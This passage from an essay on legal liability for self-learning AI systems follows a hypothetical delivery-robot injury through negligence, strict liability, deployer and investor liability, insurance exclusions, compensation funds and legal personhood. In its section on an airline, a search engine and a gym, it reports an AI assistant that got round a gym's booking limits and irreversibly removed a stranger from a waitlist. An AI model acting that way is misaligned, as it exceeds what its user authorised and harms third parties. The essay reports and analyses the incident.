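The senators' claim about incentives is plausible, and economists have tested similar claims elsewhere. The longest record is on workplace injuries. In the early twentieth century, American states replaced injured workers' negligence suits with compensation that employers pay regardless of fault. Moore and Viscusi, in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), compared workplace death rates with benefit levels across states, and estimated that deaths would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation. But Fishback, in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose after states made the change. One likely reason is that miners, who earned more by working faster, had less to lose from an injury once compensation was certain.

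That explanation hardly applies to pedestrians, who gain nothing by getting close to a robot. For injuries to strangers, the first result is probably the better guide, although employers control their workplaces much more directly than developers control a system that keeps learning.

The evidence on innovation is less favorable to strict liability. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo studied what happened after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990 and patients sued the large chemical companies that had supplied its materials. The suppliers were richer than the implant maker but earned very little from implants, and several stopped selling to the industry. After the lawsuits, implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting in these materials did not change significantly.

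The case of a small robot company that depends on a large laboratory's model is fairly similar. If the laboratory had to answer for everything its customers' systems later learned, it might stop supplying companies whose business was worth less than the risk. Patents are an imperfect measure, though, because a patent count includes both useful and dangerous implants.

Vaccines are a starker example. As the US Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers withdrew from the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove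 fault.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers that kind of fund and the special rules for nuclear accidents as possible models for AI, but questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Nuclear power also offers little evidence about incentives. American law has capped reactor operators' liability since 1957, and regulators have inspected the reactors throughout, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

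Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) may reconcile some of these results. It compared American manufacturers' research spending with their liability insurance costs, and found that research rose with liability at low and moderate levels but fell when liability became very high. Companies seem to respond to liability by designing safer products until it gets so high that they give up on the product. None of these industries sold anything that changed its own behaviour after sale, so nobody knows how high liability would have to be to have that effect on self-improving AI.

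### Pricing out useful systems

LawAI's commentary calls the effect on innovation the strongest argument against strict liability. It responds that developers would pay only for harm they cause, so a system whose benefits exceed its harms should still be worth building.

This holds only if the developer can collect enough of the benefits. Suppose the robots earn the developer €1,500 a week and are worth another €3,000 to housebound customers who pay nothing extra for delivery. Society gains €4,500 and loses €2,000 in injuries, but a developer that pays for every injury loses money and shuts the service down. Charging those customers more would often solve the problem, but it would work less well for benefits such as published research, which anyone can use without paying.

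Strict liability for robots alone could also distort the choice between robots and people. If the grocery chain used couriers on cargo bikes, it would pay only for injuries they caused carelessly. A robot fleet that hurt fewer people overall might then cost more to run than the couriers, because someone would have to pay for all of its accidents. Making businesses strictly liable for couriers as well could fix this, but few supporters of AI liability seem eager to do that.

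Strict liability for every developer could drive out firms that cannot afford insurance and leave the market to the largest laboratories. The Future of Life Institute would avoid this by exempting startups and other downstream businesses. But small developers can injure people too, and they may have less money for testing, so the exemption removes strict liability in cases where the injured person might badly need it.

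The robot case is one of them. Without review, the fleet would be expected to cause 0.26 injuries a year, so the developer would need more than 1,900 such fleets to reach the model bill's threshold of 500. The developer also does not train frontier models. A court applying existing law would be very unlikely to treat delivery robots as abnormally dangerous, so for now the walker has to rely on negligence or product law.

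If a legislature extended strict liability to delivery robots, the developer would owe the walker €400,000 whether or not it had reviewed the updates, and even if the robots had no defect. The developer would still skip the weekly review, because paying for the extra injuries would cost €400 a week less, but it would have good reason to change the scoring rule. The walker would win more easily than under any of the other rules, but would still be €300,000 short because the developer has only €100,000 in its accounts.

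## The view that whoever puts the system to use should answer

The rules considered so far make the developer responsible for most of the walker's claim, but it can pay only a quarter of it. A grocery chain can probably pay all of it. Supporters of this view have a stronger argument, which is that the chain made the decisions closest to the injury. It chose to deliver by robot, picked the streets and the hours, and decided how many staff would monitor the robots. It also earns money from every trip. The walker can easily find the chain, whereas finding out who trained the robots might take months.

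In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) compares AI systems with staff. A company that hired people to write summaries would answer for their mistakes, and a company whose human agent signed a contract would have to honour it. Schneier thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise companies could replace people with cheaper software and also avoid liability when it goes wrong.

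That would restore the claim that the walker lost when the chain replaced a courier with a robot, though the UK taskforce does not think English law goes this far. The comparison with staff is also imperfect, because a business is not usually liable for harm caused by independent contractors. A robot that the chain's staff load and send out resembles an employee, but one that an outside company retrains every week is somewhat like a contractor.

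### An economic model of who checks

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, models a person who takes advice from an AI tool, such as an engineer with a design to approve. The engineer chooses between a safe option, which earns nothing, and a risky one, which earns V. With probability q, the risky option causes strangers harm H, which is larger than V. The engineer then also loses d in reputation, for which nobody compensates him.

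The tool is reliable with probability p, and its advice is then correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is right only half the time. The engineer can check the advice at a cost k, and the check exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can pay to raise p beforehand, but its customers cannot see whether it has done so.

Making the engineer liable leads to good decisions because the option that is best for him is then also best for society. To society, the risky option is worth its benefit (V) minus the expected losses from harm (H) and damaged reputation (d). An engineer who has to pay for the harm takes all three into account. If the developer pays instead, the engineer considers V and d but ignores H.

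De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 30%, k = 0.2 and m = 80%. The amounts can be read as thousands of euros. If the tool is reliable half the time, it recommends the risky option in 60% of cases and is wrong in an eighth of those.

| After the tool recommends the risky option | Engineer follows the advice | Engineer checks it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that he goes ahead | 100% | 67% |
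| Chance of harm | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| His expected gain if he is liable | €1,000 | €1,867 |
| His expected gain if the developer is liable | €3,500 | €2,367 |

A check costs the engineer €200 and makes him drop a third of the projects, many of them harmless, but it prevents four fifths of the harm to strangers. He will pay for it if he is liable, but not if the developer is liable instead.

An engineer with a lot of reputation to lose, however, may check a tool even when the developer would pay for any harm. He may also avoid a useful tool because he knows he would be tempted not to check it.

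The bigger complication is that a developer that owes nothing for harm spends nothing on improvement, because customers won't pay more for accuracy they cannot see. Making the user liable therefore leads to more checking but a worse tool. With the figures above, and the cost of improvement that De Chiara and colleagues assume, the extra checking is worth the loss in accuracy if the tool starts out reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time. A less reliable tool is not worth using. If the tool is more reliable, society does better to make the developer pay for harm, because further improvement is then worth more than checking.

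Making the user liable also has no advantage when the risky option would be worth taking even without advice. The engineer then makes the same choices under either rule, and only developer liability improves the tool. A compromise that makes the user liable unless he checked further weakens the case for plain user liability, although users would have to prove that they checked, and some would check only to shift the liability.

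If everyone can see how accurate the tool is, however, liability on the user gives both parties the right incentives, because customers will pay more for a safer product. The robots come fairly close to meeting this condition, since the chain's staff could measure how much room they leave people. The chain could then pay less for robots that crowd people, so its liability would affect the developer through the developer's prices. But the model treats accuracy as settled before the sale, and the robots change every week, so the chain could learn little about week 30 from a measurement in week 5. De Chiara and colleagues also assume that whoever is liable can pay, which the robots' developer can't.

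### People who chose the system and people who did not

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks who was in a position to take care. A client who replaces his lawyer with an AI tool has chosen to rely on it. If he bears the loss from its bad advice, he has a reason to be careful about what he trusts. He mainly needs the developer to be honest about what the tool does badly.

A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car did not choose to use the car's AI and may not know it has any. She could hardly have avoided the system, so making her bear the loss would not make anyone safer. The same is true of a hospital patient whose doctor relies on an AI reading of a scan. Herbosch would give such outsiders a claim against both the developer and the deployer.

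Herbosch would hold developers and deployers to different standards, though. Developers would be strictly liable, except where a deployer made an informed choice to take the risk, or where much of the system's benefit goes to society at large. Public subsidies or compulsory insurance could then cover part of the loss. Deployers would be liable only in negligence, but the care they owed would rise with their understanding of the system. A doctor who used a simple scan classifier and knew its weaknesses well would face something close to strict liability. The owner of an autonomous car would face a lower standard, because they could not know most of what might go wrong with it.

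When a deployer cannot supervise each action, Herbosch looks at its decision to use the system and keep using it. This works well for a system that keeps learning. Nobody at the grocery chain could approve every pass on the pavement, but the chain sent the robots out again each week, and a decision that was reasonable in week 1 may have been careless by week 20.

If the standard depends on what a chain knew, a chain that never asked what its robots had learned might owe less care than one that did. Courts could avoid this problem by counting what the chain would have found out if it had asked reasonable questions.

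Herbosch also notes that deployers have no overarching duty of care in American law, so whether they owe one depends a good deal on their relationship with the injured person. This matters more when a system gives bad advice than when a robot hits someone on a pavement, where the duty of care is well established.

### An airline, a search engine and a gym

In each of the following three cases, someone put an AI system to use and then had to explain what it did, though none of the cases depended on self-improvement.

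In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

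The decision does not bind other courts, but its answer to the separate-entity argument is hard to fault. Clayton Utz's *The Secret Agent* takes the same view of AI agents in Australia. The question of care was unusually easy because Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers with the fare rules on its own website. Nobody has written down such rules for how a robot should pass people in the street.

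The German ruling of June 2026 concerned the AI summaries in Google's search results. Google argued that users could check the information themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court held Google liable anyway, because the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Ordinary search results link to what other people have written, but a summary rewrites it, and the court treated the new text as Google's own.

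Google both developed the system and put it to use, so the ruling offers little guidance on how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a separate company that uses its system. Its treatment of warnings is more useful. In a separate case, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. A warning telling users to double-check would hardly protect him, because the damage comes from what other people read and believe.

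Schneier estimates that Google publishes 16,000 errors a second in its summaries, based on a 10% error rate and 5 trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the true figure is probably lower. Liability for errors on this scale could still end the product, and Schneier would welcome that liability if it forced Google to make serious errors very rare.

The Australian case has not produced a ruling. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, a man known as Andrew asked an AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant reportedly got round the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. It also discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the waitlist. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) notes that the agent could not reverse the removal.

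Accounts differ on what Andrew asked for. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant removed the stranger after Andrew asked it to move him up the list. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* says that, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC, the first cancellation came before he had asked for anything. The order of events could decide whether Andrew was careless. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that no legitimate feature of the system allowed what Andrew had asked for. But if the assistant acted first, Andrew had done little more than ask for a gym class.

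Axios lists several parties who might share responsibility when an agent does harm: the model's maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Here the gym might also be responsible, since its system lacked an obvious safeguard. The stranger lost only a place in a queue, so a negligence claim against Andrew would probably fail because the law doesn't compensate that kind of loss. A complaint to the gym under the membership contract looks more promising.

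ASD advises people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to approve the agents' actions, especially those that may affect other users. A court could use advice like this to judge whether a user took reasonable care. But booking a gym class sounds like the sort of low-risk task ASD has in mind, so only the advice about approval would have helped.

### How contracts move the loss

Contracts often determine who bears the loss in the end. A developer can disclaim responsibility for errors and tell customers to verify the output. It can cap what it owes them, for instance at the fees they paid. It can also demand an indemnity, which is a promise from the customer to cover the developer's liability. Each customer can then try to impose similar terms on its own customers.

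Suppose the developer's contract requires the grocery chain to cover any claim over the robots. If a court held the developer and the chain jointly liable for the walker's injury, the walker could collect €400,000 from the chain. The chain could otherwise claim a share of that from the developer, but under the contract it would bear the whole loss, even if the developer was mostly at fault.

Developers can also indemnify users. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages people to use the product and commits Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. This addresses the main weakness of user liability in their model, because the developer again loses money when its product does harm.

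The walker never agreed to these terms, and a contract can take rights away only from people who agreed to it. The companies can therefore decide which of them finally pays, but they cannot waive the walker's claim.

The law limits how far a contract can exclude liability. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, so a shopper hit at the front door would keep that claim. The European directive likewise stops manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe a person injured by a defective product.

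### Paying for lessons the deployer cannot see

One objection is that deployers cannot inspect or correct what a system has learned. The grocery chain did not write the scoring rule and cannot change it. Herbosch accepts that a deployer without the relevant expertise may have only the system's own explanations to rely on. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm.

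Supporters of this view reply that a deployer can refuse a system, limit it or demand an indemnity without understanding how it works. The chain could have declined each update until someone had tested it, made the robots slow down near people, or kept them off narrow pavements. It could have bought from a developer that explained its robots' behaviour better, which Herbosch counts as a sign of care. Before signing, it could also have insisted that the developer carry insurance, since an indemnity is worth little if the developer cannot pay.

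This reply is convincing for a chain that is buying a whole fleet. It is much less so for Andrew, who could hardly negotiate terms with the company behind his assistant. Many small businesses that deal with a large laboratory are probably closer to his position than to the chain's. (A deployer that retrains the system itself has less excuse, since it then controls some of the learning.)

Supervision also has practical limits. A deployer that checked every action would lose most of the benefit of using the system. Herbosch warns that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, and that they learn to ignore real alarms after frequent false ones. An employee who watched the robots all day would probably notice less than one who measured a few passes each week.

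### What the grocery chain would owe

If the law treated the robots like staff, as Schneier proposes, the chain would owe the walker the full €400,000, as it would for a careless courier. It could then try to recover up to €100,000 from the developer.

Under existing law, the walker would have to prove that the chain itself was careless, because it probably owes none of the special duties that hospitals and schools cannot hand over to others. The walker has a reasonable chance of proving this. Suppose the chain could have paid a shop worker €50 a week to watch the robots for two hours and measure how much room they left. By Learned Hand's test, this would have been worth doing if it cut the weekly chance of injury, originally 0.5%, by more than 0.0125 percentage points, which is one injury in 40. The chain would also have had to slow or withdraw the robots once it knew they left too little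 room, but a court could still easily find that a reasonable chain would have checked.

In that case the chain would be liable for €400,000, and the walker would collect all of it. This result depends on the close passing having been visible for some time. If the robots had started passing closely only in week 30, the chain would have had almost no chance to notice, and the walker would have to rely on the developer and its €100,000.

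## Whether investors, insurers or the system itself should pay

A court could order the developer to pay the walker €400,000, but the developer has only €100,000. If the grocery chain is not liable, the walker goes without the other €300,000 unless someone who neither trained the robots nor sent them out pays it. That could be the fund that owns 40% of the developer, an insurer, a compensation scheme or, under one proposal, the robots themselves.

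### What a developer with little to lose will do

A lack of assets affects safety as well as compensation. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. Since they can lose only $30,000, they take no more care than if the harm were $30,000. They may also take up a dangerous activity they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

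Take the case with near-miss reports, where review cuts the weekly risk from 1% to 0.1%, and suppose the developer is strictly liable. The weekly value of review is then:

- to society, 0.9% × €400,000 = €3,600
- to the developer, 0.9% × €100,000 = €900

Review costs €2,000, which is less than it saves society but more than it saves the developer. The developer would gain from review only if it had more than about €222,000 to lose.

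Negligence law does slightly better than strict liability here, because a careful developer owes nothing. In Shavell's model, review therefore removes all of the developer's liability, which makes it worth paying €2,000 a week for if the developer has more than €200,000. A developer with €210,000 would review its updates under negligence but not under strict liability. The robots' developer has well under €200,000, so it would not review its updates under either rule.

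A developer with limited assets also has less reason to withdraw a harmful service. In the original figures, the robots earned €1,500 a week and caused €2,000 of expected injuries, so a solvent developer would lose money under strict liability. This developer expects to pay only €500 a week, so it keeps €1,000 and continues to operate the robots.

Cheap precautions can still be worthwhile. If changing the scoring rule cost €10,000 once and worked as well as review, a saving of €900 a week would cover the cost in the twelfth week. The problem is worse for expensive ongoing work, such as testing every update, which a system that keeps learning is especially likely to need.

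### Why shareholders normally owe nothing

Limited liability protects the fund. If the developer fails, the fund's shares become worthless, but the fund does not have to pay the developer's debts. This lets people invest in many companies without supervising each one or risking everything they own.

The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that this protection should not extend to injuries. A bank can charge a thinly funded company more interest, but a pedestrian has no chance to bargain. They proposed that shareholders pay the unpaid damages in proportion to their stakes. The fund would then owe the walker €120,000, or 40% of the shortfall.

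Together, the shareholders would have reason to care about the whole €400,000. But an injured person might have to pursue many of them, some abroad, and rich investors could sell their shares to people with fewer assets. California had a rule of this kind until 1931. Limited liability is now the norm, so the walker would need a recognised legal ground for making the shareholders pay.

A court can make a company's owners pay by "piercing the corporate veil", which means disregarding the company's separate existence. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court described this as a remedy for misuse of the corporate form, most notably fraud.

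A company's lack of money is rarely enough by itself to make its owners liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. Its owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable, and that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. The walker would have a better argument if the fund had emptied the developer's accounts after the near-miss reports arrived.

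### Taking part in the harmful activity

A shareholder can also be liable for its own actions. American hazardous-waste law is a useful precedent because polluting companies have often gone bankrupt, leaving the government to look for someone else to pay. CERCLA, a 1980 statute, requires the owners and operators of a polluted site to pay for its clean-up, regardless of fault.

*Bestfoods* concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, where inspectors found thousands of leaking drums, some of them exploding. The plant's operator had been a wholly owned subsidiary of CPC, later renamed Bestfoods. A trial court held CPC liable because it owned the subsidiary and was active on its board.

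The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and asked whether CPC had operated the plant, rather than whether it had controlled the company that owned it. An investor can monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator, but it risks liability when its involvement in the facility goes well beyond what is normal for an owner. The Court sent the case back because a CPC employee named Williams, who held no position at the subsidiary, had issued instructions on environmental matters at the plant.

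The robots' training is the equivalent of the plant. The fund is acting as an investor if it approves the developer's annual budget, but if one of its staff tells the engineers every Monday to release the update without review, the fund is behaving much more like Williams's employer.

CERCLA covers pollution, but some courts have applied the same idea to personal injuries. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA, Inc*, a case about a refinery fire that killed two workers, the Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a parent company could be liable for directly taking part in a wrong. To be liable, the parent had to have not only imposed budget cuts but also directed how the subsidiary carried them out, disregarding the subsidiary's interests. One judge warned that extending the rule to routine shareholder control could expose parent companies to many more lawsuits.

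This leaves a gap for AI. A fund could demand such rapid growth that the developer had no money for testing, and still avoid liability as long as it let the developer decide what to cut.

A third way around limited liability is to show that the fund aided the developer's wrong. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person can be liable for knowingly giving substantial help to someone who is breaching a duty. The fund's money was certainly substantial help, but investing in a company that later proves careless is not the same as knowingly supporting its carelessness. The claim would be more plausible if the fund had read the near-miss reports and then paid for 50 more robots on condition that nobody slowed the robots down.

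### Lenders and the retreat by Congress

American law briefly went much further with lenders. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990) concerned a bankrupt cloth-printing works in Georgia. Fleet had lent the business money, secured by its unpaid customer bills and its plant. Environmental officials later found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos, and spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them.

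The appeals court held that a lender could be liable without running the plant or making any decision about waste, if it was so involved in the company's management that it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose". The court did not finally decide whether Fleet was liable, but it refused to end the case in Fleet's favour.

Critics thought such a rule would discourage loans to companies with waste problems and make lenders avoid getting involved in those problems. The court instead expected lenders to investigate a borrower's waste systems, charge more if those systems were poor and insist on improvements, which would give borrowers a reason to make them.

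A similar rule for AI investors could work well in the robot case. If the fund had to cover the €300,000 shortfall, weekly review would save it €2,700 a week in expected damages, so it would gain even by paying for the €2,000 review itself. With a seat on the board, it could easily find out whether anyone was doing the reviews.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that an investor will insist on precautions if it can observe whether the company takes them. If it can't, it may charge more for funding instead, which leaves the company with fewer assets to lose and less reason to be careful.

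Lenders objected strongly to *Fleet Factors*. The Environmental Protection Agency responded with a rule that required actual participation in management (Environmental Law Reporter, 1993). Another court struck the rule down in 1994. According to Sheh's *Lender Liability and the Corporate Veil*, Congress then settled the matter in a statute that President Clinton signed on 30 September 1996.

Under the resulting text, in GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a lender becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the facility much as a manager would. The "capacity to influence" a facility, or an unused right to control it, does not make a lender liable. A lender can also inspect the site, put environmental conditions in the loan and enforce them without becoming liable.

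This was a reasonable compromise for banks, since it removed the penalty for checking on a borrower, but it didn't give them a reason to check. A lender that never asks about waste is as safe from liability as one that inspects every month. If AI investors had the same protection, lawmakers would need another way to make them care about what a system was learning.

### What a board seat changes

The fund's director owes duties to the developer. Courts presume that a director who sits on two companies' boards is acting for whichever company the meeting concerns. The Supreme Court called this "changing hats" in *Bestfoods*. The presumption weakens if the director does something that plainly harms the developer and benefits the fund. For example, the fund might also own part of the grocery chain and use its board seat to push for the release of robots that the developer's engineers wanted to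 hold back.

The Environmental Law Reporter's *Kelley v. Tiscornia* (1993) summarises a case in which a bank had two representatives on a polluter's board, consulted the company regularly and demanded new managers. The court still held that the bank had not taken part in managing the contaminated sites.

A board seat therefore does little by itself to make the fund liable. It matters mainly as a source of evidence, because board papers may show that the fund knew about the near misses, and minutes may show what its director told the engineers to do. A director who personally ordered the release of robots known to be dangerous could also be liable as an individual.

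The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability takes a similar approach. It also treats a company as a developer if the company controls a frontier developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. A parent company with that authority could be liable without a court having to pierce the corporate veil. Passive investors, lenders, licensors and individual board members who lack that authority are exempt.

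That test would cover an investor that ran the training programme, but probably not one that used its votes once a year to cut the testing budget. A broader test could include any investor that knowingly blocked a safety measure. It would be harder to apply, but it would be based on the sort of decision investors actually make.

### Public and charitable funders

A public agency or a charity may finance AI research without expecting a profit, so the argument that whoever takes the gains should bear the losses applies to it less strongly. The argument from control applies equally, because a charity that ordered engineers to release an untested system would have contributed to the injury just as a profit-making fund would.

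The hazardous-waste cases mostly follow this approach. In *United States v. Mirabile*, summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1985), the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, had financed a polluter and had the power to take part in its management. The agency apparently did not use that power, so the court held it not liable. But in 1992 the same federal court in Pennsylvania held the United States liable for its part in pollution at an industrial plant during the Second World War.

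Public bodies often have defences that private investors lack. The American government generally cannot be sued over policy choices, which would probably include a decision to fund one robotics project rather than another. But the Future of Life Institute's bill defines a person to include government bodies, so it could cover an agency that developed or deployed a frontier model. A charity that only gives a grant usually has no shares, no vote and little control, so it would rarely be liable under any of these tests.

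A funder that commissions a system might be liable as its manufacturer. The European directive counts anyone who has a product designed or made as a manufacturer, which might include a city that paid the developer to design robots for it. The directive's list of liable businesses does not otherwise mention investors or funders.

### Making developers insure

Lawmakers could require the developer to buy liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers, instead of making investors pay. The developer is unlikely to buy full cover voluntarily. Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim spends seven tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay.

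Suppose the developer had to buy €400,000 of cover, and the insurer charged exactly the expected cost of claims. With a 1% weekly risk, the premium would be €4,000 a week, and review would cut it to €400. Review would then save the developer €3,600 a week, the same as its value to society.

If the robots still earned only €1,500 a week, the developer could not afford €4,000 a week, or even €2,400 for review and the lower premium. It could afford to spend €10,000 changing the scoring rule, and would then pay €400 a week and keep €1,100. Insurance would therefore push the developer to take the cheapest effective precaution, or to withdraw the robots if none existed.

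This works only if the insurer can tell which developers are careful. If it charges them all the same premium, a fully insured developer gains nothing from review. The developer would not even change the scoring rule, which it would have done without insurance to protect its own €100,000. The table compares several arrangements for a strictly liable developer.

| Arrangement | Weekly saving from review (before its €2,000 cost) | What the walker receives |
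| --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | €900 for the developer | €100,000 |
| Full insurance, premium reflects review | €3,600 for the developer | €400,000 |
| Full insurance, same premium for everyone | Nothing | €400,000 |
| Insurance for everything above the first €100,000, same premium for everyone | €900 for the developer | €400,000 |
| Fund liable for the shortfall | €900 for the developer and €2,700 for the fund | €400,000 |

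An insurer could easily check whether someone signs off each update and whether the robots record near misses, but it would be harder to judge how well the updates are reviewed. A system assessed in January would have changed about 50 times by December, so an annual inspection would be of limited use. It would help if the insurer could see the update records and adjust the premium during the year.

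Lawmakers could instead require developers to have a minimum level of assets. A threshold of €225,000 would make weekly review worthwhile, though the walker would still be €175,000 short. The threshold would also exclude this developer, even if its robots were safe enough that it could pay for all the harm it expected them to cause. Shavell shows that an asset requirement can still be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful a developer is, because it leaves the developer's own money at stake.

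### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Compulsory insurance also requires someone willing to sell it. The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy terms that many American insurers use. Its forms for 2026 include three that let insurers exclude generative AI. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), applies to policies on products and completed work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI.

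A broader form applies to general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it also excludes "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Insurers can choose whether to use these forms. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk as saying they allow insurers to exclude an "emerging exposure". Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

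The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. It is unclear whether this covers a delivery robot. An insurer could argue that steering is a response to what the robot's sensors detect, and that the robot was built on a general-purpose model. The developer could reply that the definition's examples are all kinds of content, not movement. American courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer, but the walker might have to wait years for an answer.

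The insurer Berkley has a much wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional services. Jones Day (2026) quotes its definition of AI, which includes systems whose decisions can influence "physical or virtual environments". That clearly covers the robots. The exclusion could also leave the fund's director uninsured for claims about the robots, which might do more than the current law on investors to make the director ask about the updates.

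AI harm may still be insurable despite these exclusions. Tran reports that major insurers are testing policies for losses caused by generative AI, and argues that private insurance works best when the victims are easy to identify and the losses easy to measure. An injury on a pavement meets both conditions. Insurers would find it much harder to price cover for an agent that could break into thousands of companies at once. If lawmakers required cover that nobody would sell, they would in effect ban the activity.

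### Compensation schemes

Another option is a scheme that pays injured people when nobody else does. Article 8(5) of the European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), allows member states to use existing schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, preferably not funded by public revenue. The schemes can cover cases where the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or where nobody can be held liable under the directive.

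A levy on delivery robots could work like the funds Shavell describes in New York and New Jersey, which paid people injured by uninsured drivers. Car insurers contributed to the New Jersey fund. If every fleet had a 1% weekly risk and its developer had €100,000, the levy would need to be €3,000 a week per fleet to cover the shortfalls, before administrative costs. At the original risk of 0.5%, it would be €1,500.

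The scheme should pay only what the walker cannot collect from the developer. The developer then still has its own €100,000 at stake, so the scheme at least does not reduce its incentive to take care. A flat levy would still make careful developers subsidise careless ones. A levy based on recorded near misses would be fairer, but it would give developers a reason to record fewer of them.

Such schemes may be cheaper than lawsuits. Shavell cites a 2002 study estimating that victims in the American tort system received only 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. But if a scheme pays without investigating, its administrators might never discover what the robots had learned. They would need to collect that information from developers, or the next walker could be hurt in the same way.

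### Making the system a legal person

The last proposal is to let the walker sue the robots. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report that the law currently classifies AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the question. They distinguish two kinds of legal person: human beings, who have legal rights because of facts about their nature, such as their dignity, and companies, which are persons because the law created them, partly to organise complicated liabilities among people.

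Compensating the walker requires only the second kind. Like a company, the robot fleet would not have to be conscious or deserve blame. Lawmakers could register it as a legal person and require a reserve of €400,000, topped up from a small charge on each delivery. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused, but in 2020 it said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

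The proposal has some practical advantages. The walker would know whom to sue, even if several companies had trained the robots or the developer had closed. The companies could argue later about who should refill the reserve. The reserve could also be protected from the developer's other creditors. Otherwise, if the developer went bankrupt, the walker might have to share the reserve's €100,000 with banks, landlords and suppliers.

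*Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, makes the usual objection that legal personality would shield the people behind the system. Suppose the law gave the fleet a reserve of €100,000 and made it the sole defendant. The walker would still be €300,000 short and could no longer sue the developer or the grocery chain for the rest. Both companies would have an incentive to assign their most dangerous activities to systems with as little money as the law allowed.

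Supporters can avoid this by keeping the developer and deployer liable as well. But then the benefit comes from the reserve, and lawmakers could require a reserve or insurance without making the robots legal persons. Losing money would not deter the robots either, unless engineers made the loss part of the robots' training score, which the developer can already do. The Future of Life Institute's bill rules out legal personality for AI models, which seems sensible as long as lawmakers can secure the same money by simpler means.

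### Who pays the missing €300,000

On the facts given, the fund owes the walker nothing. It owns 40% of the developer and has a director on the board, but nothing suggests that it told the engineers how to train the robots, knew that the robots were passing too close or misused the company to avoid paying. The fund loses the value of its shares. If its staff had ordered the engineers to skip the reviews, the walker would have a serious claim against it for the whole loss.

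The developer has no insurance, and the robots cannot be sued or own anything. Unless the grocery chain is liable or the country has a compensation scheme that covers the injury, the walker receives at most €100,000. If the law had required the developer to carry €400,000 of cover before putting its robots on the pavement, and the policy had no AI exclusion, the walker would receive the full amount once the developer's liability was established.

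## Whether developers can foresee what a system will teach itself

Whether the walker's injury was foreseeable depends on how precisely a reasonable developer would have had to predict it.

| What the developer would have had to expect at launch | Could it have expected this? |
| --- | --- |
| This robot will hit this walker in week 30 | No |
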